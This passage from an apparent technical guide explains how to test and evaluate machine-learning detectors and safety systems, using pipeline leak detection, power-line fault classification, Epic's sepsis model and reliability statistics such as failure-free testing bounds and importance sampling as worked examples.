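Pipeline engineers have their own vocabulary for these problems. Computational pipeline monitoring (CPM) is software that infers a leak from readings such as flow, pressure and temperature. The main US guide to it is the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 1130, and federal rules require operators who use CPM on liquid pipelines to follow the institute's guidance on operation, maintenance and testing. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022) lists the four qualities that the guide is concerned with:

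| Measure | What it means for a leak detector |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How small a leak the system can detect, and how quickly |
| Reliability | How well it detects real leaks without raising false alarms |
| Accuracy | How close its estimates of the leak's size and position are |
| Robustness | How well it keeps working when conditions change or an instrument fails |

A leak detector's sensitivity describes how long it takes to detect a leak of a given size. Suppose a pipeline carries 1,000 cubic metres of oil an hour, and the meters at each end have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cubic metres an hour. The difference between the two meters then has a standard deviation of 2.8 cubic metres an hour. If the software compares the meters every hour and sounds an alarm when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 8.5 cubic metres an hour, it will raise about 12 false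 alarms a year and usually miss a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would catch more small leaks but cause about 200 false alarms a year.

Averaging over a day reduces random errors and lowers the three-standard-deviation threshold to 1.7 cubic metres an hour. The software can then find the smaller leak, but up to 120 cubic metres of oil may have escaped by then. Averaging does not remove a constant error in a meter, and this example ignores changes in the amount of oil held in the pipe. The American Petroleum Institute's *Pipeline Variable Uncertainties and Their Effects on Leak Detectability* (TR 1149, 2015) gives procedures for a full calculation, so an operator can check whether a supplier's claimed sensitivity is possible with the installed meters.

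Such a calculation applies to only one pipeline. The American Petroleum Institute's *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquid Pipelines* (2002), an earlier edition of the guide, advises operators to establish detection limits for each system and perhaps for each segment. Oil & Gas Journal's *Method gives realistic analysis of leak-detection systems* (2005) describes one way to do this. Engineers add artificial leaks of many sizes to recorded data, run the software on the result, and map the probability of detection. This map is much more informative for an operator than a single figure for the smallest detectable leak.

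Field results are less encouraging than most specifications. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) analysed incident reports to the US pipeline regulator from January 2010 to July 2012. Along hazardous-liquid pipeline routes, CPM was working during 86 releases and was first to identify 17 of them (20 per cent). Control rooms and their software were first to identify about 17 per cent of all 197 releases along these routes, while members of the public were first to identify 45 (23 per cent).

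The study's figures for ordinary SCADA monitoring are less consistent. It reports that SCADA identified 43 of 152 releases, but its table of how releases were first noticed lists only 23 for SCADA and CPM together. The study relied on what companies reported and did not check it.

The 20 per cent also differs from recall, because some leaks were probably too small for the software to detect, and an alarm does not count as a detection if a passer-by reported the leak even five minutes earlier. The reports do not count false alarms, so they cannot be used to calculate precision. They do show that a company should not assume that its software will be the first to detect a spill. The figures are 14 years old and mostly describe conventional software, so they are a useful baseline for a machine-learning system but a poor guide to how well one would perform.

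### Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. The right threshold depends on costs. If an inspection costs £500 and a timely alarm avoids £100,000 of damage, it is worthwhile to inspect whenever the chance of a real event exceeds 500 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5 per cent. Even the detector with only 2 per cent real alarms is therefore worth having, since its 535 inspections cost £267,500 a year and avoid £1 million of damage.

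That does not make its threshold the best one. The table compares it with two stricter settings, using invented figures for the same plant.

| Threshold | Events found, out of 10 | False alarms a year | Cost of inspections | Cost of missed events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 20 | £13,000 | £400,000 | £413,000 |
| Medium | 9 | 150 | £79,500 | £100,000 | £179,500 |
| Low | 10 | 525 | £267,500 | £0 | £267,500 |

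Moving from the medium to the low threshold finds one more event but requires 376 more inspections, which cost £188,000. That is more than the £100,000 of damage avoided, so the medium threshold is best. If a missed event cost £1 million, the low threshold would be best by a wide margin. The operator should compare the extra events with the extra alarms at each step, because the average over all alarms hides how they change between thresholds. The comparison needs records that are kept out of the final test, and with only ten events the counts are uncertain.

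The consequences of an error also depend on the event. A detector may need a low threshold for a chlorine leak and a high one for a slow drip, even if it scores both in the same way. A false alarm can have much worse consequences than an unnecessary inspection if the system acts automatically, as a protective relay does when it disconnects a power line.

The number of alarms that staff can handle sets a second limit. Suppose each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, and the operator on each 12-hour shift can spare one hour for this work. The control room can then handle four alarms a day, but 200 detectors like the one in the example would produce about 288 false alarms a day. To stay within four, each detector may raise only about seven a year, or 1.4 per 100,000 minutes. This is close to the figure that Axelsson reached for computer networks. A supplier's test of a single detector will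 not reveal the problem, so the limit should apply to the control room's total.

If the cost calculation leads to more alarms than staff can investigate, the company can hire more people, send less urgent alarms to maintenance planners, or make the detector wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the plant example, an alarm could require two flagged minutes in a row. If false flags are independent, this would cut false alarms from 525 a year to about one every two years. It would delay detection by about a minute, and the detector would still catch almost every one-hour event. But false flags are seldom independent in practice. A faulty sensor can produce an hour of them, which the two-minute rule would not filter out.

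## Staging the tests from archived data to live plant

A detector that scores well on recorded data can still fail in a control room, where readings arrive late, sensors drop out and staff react to the alarms. Operators therefore test in stages, each closer to the real plant. The table lists six stages, based on CISA's advice to start on test systems.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that permits the next stage |
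|---|---|---|---|
| Archived data | Whether the model beats the baseline on past events | Faults in live data; events missing from the archive | A lead over the baseline on later events and, if the claim covers new sites, on unseen sites |
| Simulation | Behaviour in rare or dangerous events | Anything the simulator's designers left out | Success on the critical events, including with failed sensors |
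| Hardware in the loop | Delays, incompatible equipment, a fallback that does not start | How staff behave; how old or badly wired equipment behaves | Every output arrives in time and the fallback works in every trial |
| Shadow mode | Accuracy and number of alarms on live data | Whether anyone would use the output well | Live scores close to the archived ones, and no more alarms than staff can handle |
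| Limited live use | Effect on decisions and on the service | Rare failures; effects of using it everywhere | A better outcome than at comparison sites, with no loss of safety |
| Full use | Long-term effects and rare failures | What would have happened without it, unless some sites still lack it | None, but the system must keep meeting its written threshold |

As with the written claim, the company should put numbers in the last column before the first test. CISA suggests starting with rough, cheap tests because engineers can repeat them quickly.

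### Archived data and leakage

Archived data provide the cheapest test, but the test is easy to get wrong. The usual mistake is leakage, in which the model uses information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Leakage raises the score without improving the model.

Suppose the generator company has hourly vibration readings from 10 bearing failures, each of which took 48 hours to develop. Suppose also that every failure looked different, so studying nine would not help anyone recognise the tenth. The company tries a simple model that gives each new reading the label of the most similar reading in the training data.

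An engineer puts a random 80 per cent of the readings in the training file and the rest in the test file. Vibration changes little in an hour, so the reading most like a test reading is usually the one just before or after it. The chance that at least one of these neighbours is in the training file is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent. The model therefore detects about 96 per cent of the fault readings, although it has learned nothing that would help it detect a new failure. If the engineer instead keeps all the readings from two of the ten failures for the test, the most similar training readings will mostly come from healthy machines, and recall will fall close to zero.

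Splitting by event means putting all the readings from one failure in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by time means training on earlier records and testing on later ones, as in real use. It requires a gap between the two periods. The generator system warns up to 90 days ahead, so the correct label for a reading in December may depend on a failure in February. If the test period starts in January, the company should leave the previous 90 days out of the training set, because nobody could have known all their labels by then. Splitting by site means keeping every record from some plants out of training, which tests whether the model works at a new plant.

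The written claim determines how the data must be split. A company that wants to use a model on its own machines next year should split by event and time, while a supplier that sells to other companies should also split by site. Strict splits leave few independent failures for the test. With 50 failures, the company can train on 49, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each failure. This uses every failure but ignores the order in which they happened.

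Leakage can also come from an input that records someone's reaction to the event. If the archive includes orders for spare parts, the model may learn that an order for a bearing often comes before a bearing failure. It will score well even on a strict split, but the mechanic who placed the order already knew about the problem.

### Simulated faults on a power line

Archives seldom contain enough dangerous events, so engineers simulate them. For example, a protective relay has to recognise a short circuit within milliseconds and trip a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, but few detailed recordings of real faults are public.

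In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) argue that readers cannot interpret a score in this field unless the study specifies seven things. They demonstrate the framework on PROTECT-90, a public set of 9,022 simulated episodes on one 90-kilovolt network layout.

| What a study must specify | Choice in the demonstration |
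|---|---|
| Protection objective | Identify the type of fault; estimate its position on the line |
| Physical system | One simulated network of double lines, with varied loads and faults |
| Measurements | Voltage and current in three phases at eight relays, synchronised and free of noise |
| Timing | Windows of 20 milliseconds, starting every 5 milliseconds, within 80 milliseconds of the fault |
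| Targets and valid samples | Ten fault types, plus "no fault begins in this window"; position scored only on windows in which a fault begins |
| Training and validation | Five rounds, each tested on a different fifth of the episodes, with no episode on both sides |
| Outputs | Average scores, errors by fault type and position, effects of degraded data, running time |

A small neural network identified the type of fault almost perfectly, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the 11 classes) of 0.991. Although 90 per cent of the windows contained no fault onset, a program that always answered "no onset" would have a macro F1 of only about 0.09.

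The network was much worse at locating faults. Its average error was 10.20 per cent of the line's length, or about 5 kilometres on a 50-kilometre line. If faults occur evenly along a line, always guessing the midpoint gives an average error of 25 per cent, so the network had learned something useful. But a repair crew would still have a long stretch to search. Increasing the window to 50 milliseconds reduced the error only to 9.92 per cent.

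Removing sensors affected fault location far more than fault classification. With data from a single relay, the macro F1 for fault type was still 0.986, but the location error rose to 22.22 per cent, little better than guessing the midpoint. With the two relays at the ends of one line, the location error was 19.65 per cent.

Oelhaf and colleagues also trained models on clean data and tested them on degraded data. The change that most harmed fault location was a crude simulation of saturation, in which an instrument cannot measure the full current. It raised the network's error to 24.36 per cent. A model built from decision trees had a larger error than the network on clean data (14.78 per cent) but a smaller one under saturation (20.56 per cent). For fault type, however, the network's macro F1 never fell below 0.959, while heavy noise cut the decision-tree model's from 0.745 to 0.274. A buyer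 therefore cannot tell from scores on clean data which model will perform better on degraded data.

Part of the gap between the models came from the interval between window starts, a setting few buyers would think to ask about. When the researchers increased it from 5 to 10 milliseconds, the decision-tree model's macro F1 for fault type rose from 0.745 to about 0.97.

A conventional method located faults more accurately than any of the learned models. It calculates the distance to the fault from the line's electrical properties and synchronised measurements at both ends. Its average error was 5.42 per cent on the same 20-millisecond windows, and 2.74 per cent when it made one estimate per fault after the current had settled. The comparison was unequal because the conventional method also received the line's exact properties, the faulted line and the type of fault, while the learned models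 received only the waveforms. But a utility usually knows the properties of its own lines, so this is a sensible baseline for a supplier to beat. The researchers did not test the conventional method on degraded data, where its advantage might shrink.

The simulation leaves out events that resemble faults, such as a large motor starting or a transformer being switched on, so it cannot be used to measure how often a relay would disconnect a healthy line. The network reported a fault in three of 117,286 windows from before the faults began. At that rate, a relay that checks 200 windows a second would report a false fault about every three minutes. However, three errors are too few to estimate the rate well, and real relays can require several detections in a row, which the benchmark does not model.

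Most studies in this field also depend on simulation. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), the team's earlier survey of 119 studies, found that only 16.0 per cent used real-world data and 1.7 per cent, or two studies, released code or models. More than half did not state their sampling rate. An outsider can seldom check such results, so a utility should ask for a test on its own fault recordings, however few it has. It can also recreate those faults in the simulator and compare the simulated waveforms with the recordings. If they differ noticeably, good results on simulated faults are weak evidence of how the system would perform on the utility's own lines.

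### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real relay or controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the plant in real time. The computer sends simulated sensor signals to the device, and the device's commands change the simulation. This can expose problems that a software-only test would miss, such as a slow network or a controller that rejects the model's data format.

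This stage is necessary because a model's speed is a poor guide to the speed of the finished relay. Oelhaf and colleagues' network took about 7 millionths of a second to classify a window, but that figure excludes the time needed to collect the window, move data between relays and synchronise their clocks. The window itself covers 20 milliseconds, more than 2,700 times as long as the calculation.

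Engineers should also freeze a sensor's reading, delay the data and disconnect the model, checking each time that the fallback takes over. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not matter. It also advises operators to ask what a vendor's tests depended on, such as a particular operating system version. A successful test on one version is weak evidence that the system will work in a plant that runs another.

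### The Epic sepsis model at a new site

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, developed a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and its history shows that a deployed system can do much worse at a new site than its developer reported.

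In 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, which had not supplied data for the model's development. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

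At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations and found 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. A random 18 per cent of hospitalisations would have included about 18 per cent of the cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have needed to examine eight patients to find one case. Re-examining patients at every high score to find sepsis developing in the next four hours would have raised that number to 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

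Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of ground truth. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after that point. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

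Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but it could not have improved the area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold. The model also raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of the 183 patients.

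*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre and showed how much the model depended on clinicians' own suspicions. The area under the curve was 0.87 with every score up to discharge included, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when the study also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood test or an antibiotic. Like the order for a spare bearing, those tests and treatments showed that someone had already noticed the problem.

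Epic released a revised sepsis model in August 2022 and adopted an international definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hospitals can also tune the new model on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all tuned it this way. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model.

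This is a clear improvement, but the results still varied widely between sites. To find 60 per cent of cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At that level of recall, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

The 60 per cent also excludes some of the hardest cases. The revised model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital had ignored those early scores, as Epic recommends, the model would have found about 42 per cent of all the hospital's sepsis cases in time.

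### Shadow mode

Wong and colleagues tested the revised model while staff were responding to its alerts, which may have made it look more accurate. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if clinicians order antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

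Shadow mode avoids this problem because nobody acts on the output. A utility can run a leak detector this way by sending it a copy of the live readings and storing each alarm with its time. CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI system has no lasting access to that network. Engineers then compare the stored alarms with what happened. The trial has to include the operating conditions in the claim, such as winter, and it has to run longer when the events are rarer.

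Tufts Medicine, which runs three hospitals around Boston, used the revised sepsis model in this way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations from 11 weeks in 2024, when the model produced scores that clinical teams could not see. Tufts used the version that Epic supplies before local tuning. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the hospitalisations.

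The researchers first used the common method of giving each patient one score. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for anyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The area under the curve was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one. They then repeated the test every hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

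The hourly figures are closer to what staff would experience. The per-patient method doesn't count early false alerts for patients who develop sepsis days later. Its results also look better because half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alert.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting further alerts for eight hours after each one. The area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because an early false alert often silenced a later correct one. Wong and colleagues, however, recommend silencing repeated alerts. A hospital should therefore test its own muting rule in shadow mode, as should a waterworks that mutes repeated leak alarms.

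The silent trial raised the estimated number of false alerts per correct one from six to 24 before clinicians received any. Tuttle and colleagues do not report whether Tufts then changed its threshold or its plans. They expect local tuning to improve the results, but confirming this would require another silent trial.

Shadow mode is not always acceptable, because someone has to act if a silent detector reports a chlorine leak. The company should therefore appoint a person outside the control room to review the most serious alarms and record each intervention. Wong and colleagues say that their hospitals could not run both sepsis models silently because clinical care depended on the alerts.

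### Limited and full use

Only live use can show whether people make better decisions with the system. Epic's original model performed poorly at Michigan, yet it seems to have helped patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. MetroHealth reports that in a randomised trial in its emergency department, patients whose clinicians saw the model's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The Michigan study measured how well the model ranked patients, while this trial measured their treatment and outcomes. A mediocre warning may still help if it prompts a busy team to reassess a patient at the right time.

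The procedure around a model can matter as much as the model. RWJBarnabas Health, in New Jersey, connected another Epic model, for detecting general deterioration, to automatic calls for a rapid-response team. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18 per cent fall in mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the result as an association and notes that the team was called out more often. The extra visits may have saved lives even if the model chose patients no better than a simpler rule.

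A utility should begin live use where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, for example at one pumping station with a spare pump. At first, a person should confirm each action. If the utility introduces the system at sites in random order, as described earlier, it can measure the system's effect during the rollout. CISA also asks operators to set thresholds at which they return to a non-AI system. The utility should practise switching back during limited use, including on a night shift.

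Testing continues after a system enters full use, because suppliers keep changing their models. Each new version should be tested on archived data and then run in shadow mode beside the old one. Wong and colleagues' hospitals instead kept the original sepsis model running silently after switching to the new one, which let them compare both models on the same patients. A utility could use the same method to check that an update had improved its leak detector.

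## Working out how much evidence a rare failure demands

Tests like these often end without a failure. A protection system that fails on average once in every 200 demands would still trip correctly in all of 300 trials about 22 per cent of the time. Before testing, an operator who wants to claim that dangerous failures are rare should therefore calculate how many trials the claim needs.

### The bound for failure-free testing

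Engineers use the word "demand" for each occasion on which a system has to act. Suppose the system fails with the same probability p on every demand, and the demands are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the operator needs a run so long that a system at p would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

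(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a system handles n demands without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 3/n. Showing at most one failure per thousand demands takes 2,995 successes in a row at 95 per cent confidence, or 4,603 at 99 per cent. For a system that works continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of demands. Showing at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours takes about 30 million failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years for a single unit.

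Good systems often fail a test that allows no failures in 2,995 demands. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands on average, ten times better than the claimed limit of one in 1,000, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once during the test. An operator willing to accept one failure should plan for about 4,740 demands from the start. Extending the test only after a failure raises the chance of accepting a system at the claimed limit from 5 to about 8 per cent.

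The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. According to the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs, this limit is set per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and per hour for the rest. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculated how much failure-free evidence each limit would require.

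| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands for 95% | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours for 95% | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

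Functions that rarely have to act are much easier to test, because engineers can stage the emergencies they respond to. At ten minutes each, 2,995 staged emergencies take about three weeks of continuous testing. Engineers can't shorten the testing of a controller that runs all the time unless they can run it faster than real time.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound holds only if the demands are independent, the test conditions match the conditions of use, someone notices every failure, and the system stays the same. Machine-learning systems can easily violate all four.

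A thousand pressure readings from one afternoon are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than a thousand demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes earlier research which found that small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

A mismatch between test and real conditions can be just as damaging. Suppose 1 per cent of real demands come in freezing weather, the test included none of these, and the system fails on half of them. Its failure rate is at least 1 in 200 demands, however many summer trials it passed. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the records and in future use must have identical distributions. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode, and stops doing its critical job, when it receives a rare combination of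 inputs. Records that do not include that combination contain no evidence of the failure.

The number of apparently successful demands an operator needs as evidence is inversely proportional to the share of failures that staff notice. If staff notice only half of all failures, the operator needs about 5,990 such demands instead of 2,995. This is a serious problem for leak and intrusion detectors because their worst failures raise no alarm.

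Retraining breaks the last assumption, because the new model is a different system. If the owner retrains a model every month, each version runs for only about 730 hours. Even 1,000 identical units would collect only 730,000 hours per version, enough to support a limit of one failure in about 240,000 hours. That is within SIL 1 but well short of SIL 2. A software update has the same effect, even one meant to fix a fault, because a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount.

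*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which component versions each safety check covered and marking the check as stale when any of those components changes. A utility could apply this rule to sensors and preprocessing software as well as the model.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the classical argument. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first need to see it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

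Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often are fixed first and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the average time between failures 3.7-fold took almost 12 times as much testing.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing 10,000 copies of a system that only just met this target would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They allowed an exception for slow systems. If a system needs an input only once a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days. But slow systems usually do more work per input, so few will be that quick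 to test.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to road miles. US drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

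These results limit what anyone can learn from counting failures in operation. They do not prove that a system is unreliable or settle whether other evidence could make up for this limit.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about how a safety system was built before they test it. Bayesian inference combines this earlier evidence with test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and choosing one for convenience can add unintended optimism. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the failure rate that the assessor can defend, then uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

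Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with an assessor who has confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p. After n demands without failure, the lowest confidence in the claim that the assessor can justify is:

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose a utility claims at most one failure per thousand demands and its supplier aimed for one in 100,000. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the supplier succeeded, 755 failure-free demands are enough to reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident that the supplier succeeded needs no testing. One who is 50 per cent confident needs 2,973 failure-free demands, almost the same as in the classical calculation, and one who is 10 per cent confident needs 5,191.

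The argument therefore depends heavily on where the initial confidence comes from. One source is the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes would justify 90 per cent confidence. But testing each of those eight systems to show that it met a goal of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failure-free demands per system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source is a simple safety subsystem with no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

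The method can also use some of the evidence from before an update to assess the new version. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim for the old version. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that it is no less safe, but 170 million, more than the old version needed, if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure.

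The evidence needed to restore an assessor's confidence after a single failure can depend on how much detail the log records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, a finite run of later successes restores the assessor's confidence. If it also records the type, and the assessor has set a minimum failure rate only for both types combined, confidence drops to zero and no later run of successes can restore it.

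This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. The less detailed log hides this possibility, which makes the result dangerously optimistic. Setting a separate minimum for each type of failure makes recovery possible again. A utility should therefore log missed events and false alarms separately, and agree on both minimums before testing.

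### Making failures common in a simulator

Simulation can produce more demands than any plant, but finding rare failures still takes many runs. Plain random simulation needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a probability of 10^−r to within about 10 per cent, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). At that precision, a one-in-a-million failure would take about 100 million runs.

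Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and giving those results a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a sensor fault is present on one demand in 10,000, and the system fails on 1 per cent of those demands and on no others, so the overall failure probability is one in a million. Engineers put the fault into half of 20,000 runs and see about 100 failures. Each faulty run has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, which is one in a million. Its standard error is about 10 per cent of the estimate. Simulating faults at their real frequency would take about 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, to achieve the same precision.

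The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the system also fails once in 100,000 demands when the sensor is healthy. The 10,000 healthy runs have a 10 per cent chance of including such a failure. If they include none, the estimate is 11 times too low. If they include one, its large weight makes the estimate about nine times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Adaptive methods search for dangerous conditions automatically, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when a system has several separate kinds of failure.

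*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two of these methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain random simulation found none. But finding a failure does not show how often it will happen. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed margin of error for a limited number of runs, but such a guarantee covers only the simulated system. If the sensor fault really occurs on one demand in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low, and adding more runs will not correct it.

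### Larger fleets and more frequent events

A large fleet accumulates operating hours quickly, and about 3,400 identical pump controllers would reach 30 million hours in a year. Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that checking whether a widely used vehicle has proved safe is different from deciding whether to allow its wide use in the first place.

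Fleet data therefore come too late for the first decision to deploy. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation, but they would satisfy it only if nobody died and the software did not change in any relevant way. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that the uncertainty ought to be resolved before deployment, yet only deployment can resolve it. Operators can limit the risk by starting with a few units and adding more as safe hours accumulate, a practice called confidence bootstrapping, although the first users still bear more of the risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites an argument that this practice is inevitable because the initial safety claim has a real chance of being wrong.

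Another option is to count a more frequent event as a proxy for the rare one. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) pointed out that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), in the same work, added that self-driving cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

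The proxy also needs a stable relationship with the rare event. Suppose one in 200 pressure surges has historically burst a main. A new controller that halves the number of surges appears to halve the risk, but if one in 50 of the remaining surges bursts a main because they are larger, the number of bursts doubles. The operator should record each surge's severity and treat the proxy as evidence about bursts only if severe surges also become rarer.

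### Letting a simple safeguard carry the claim

Changing the design can reduce the evidence required far more than better statistics can. Suppose a learned controller runs a pump, and the utility wants at most one dangerous overpressure per ten million hours. Showing this by testing the controller alone would take 30 million hours. The utility could instead add a simple pressure switch that stops the pump. If the controller exceeds the pressure limit at most once in 10,000 hours, and the switch fails at most once in 1,000 demands regardless of what caused the excess, the combined rate meets the target.

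To have 95 per cent confidence in both figures together, the utility can test each at 97.5 per cent. This takes about 37,000 hours without an excess and 3,700 successful tests of the switch. Fifty identical pumping stations would accumulate those hours in a month, so the utility could repeat the test after an update if updates are not too frequent.

The calculation fails if the two parts share a weakness. If 1 per cent of the excesses come from a faulty pressure sensor that the switch also relies on, the dangerous rate becomes about 11 times the target. Separate software does not guarantee independence either. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The switch therefore needs its own sensor, power supply and way of stopping the pump, and it must act quickly enough to prevent damage. Engineers should test it under the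 conditions that the controller's errors would create.

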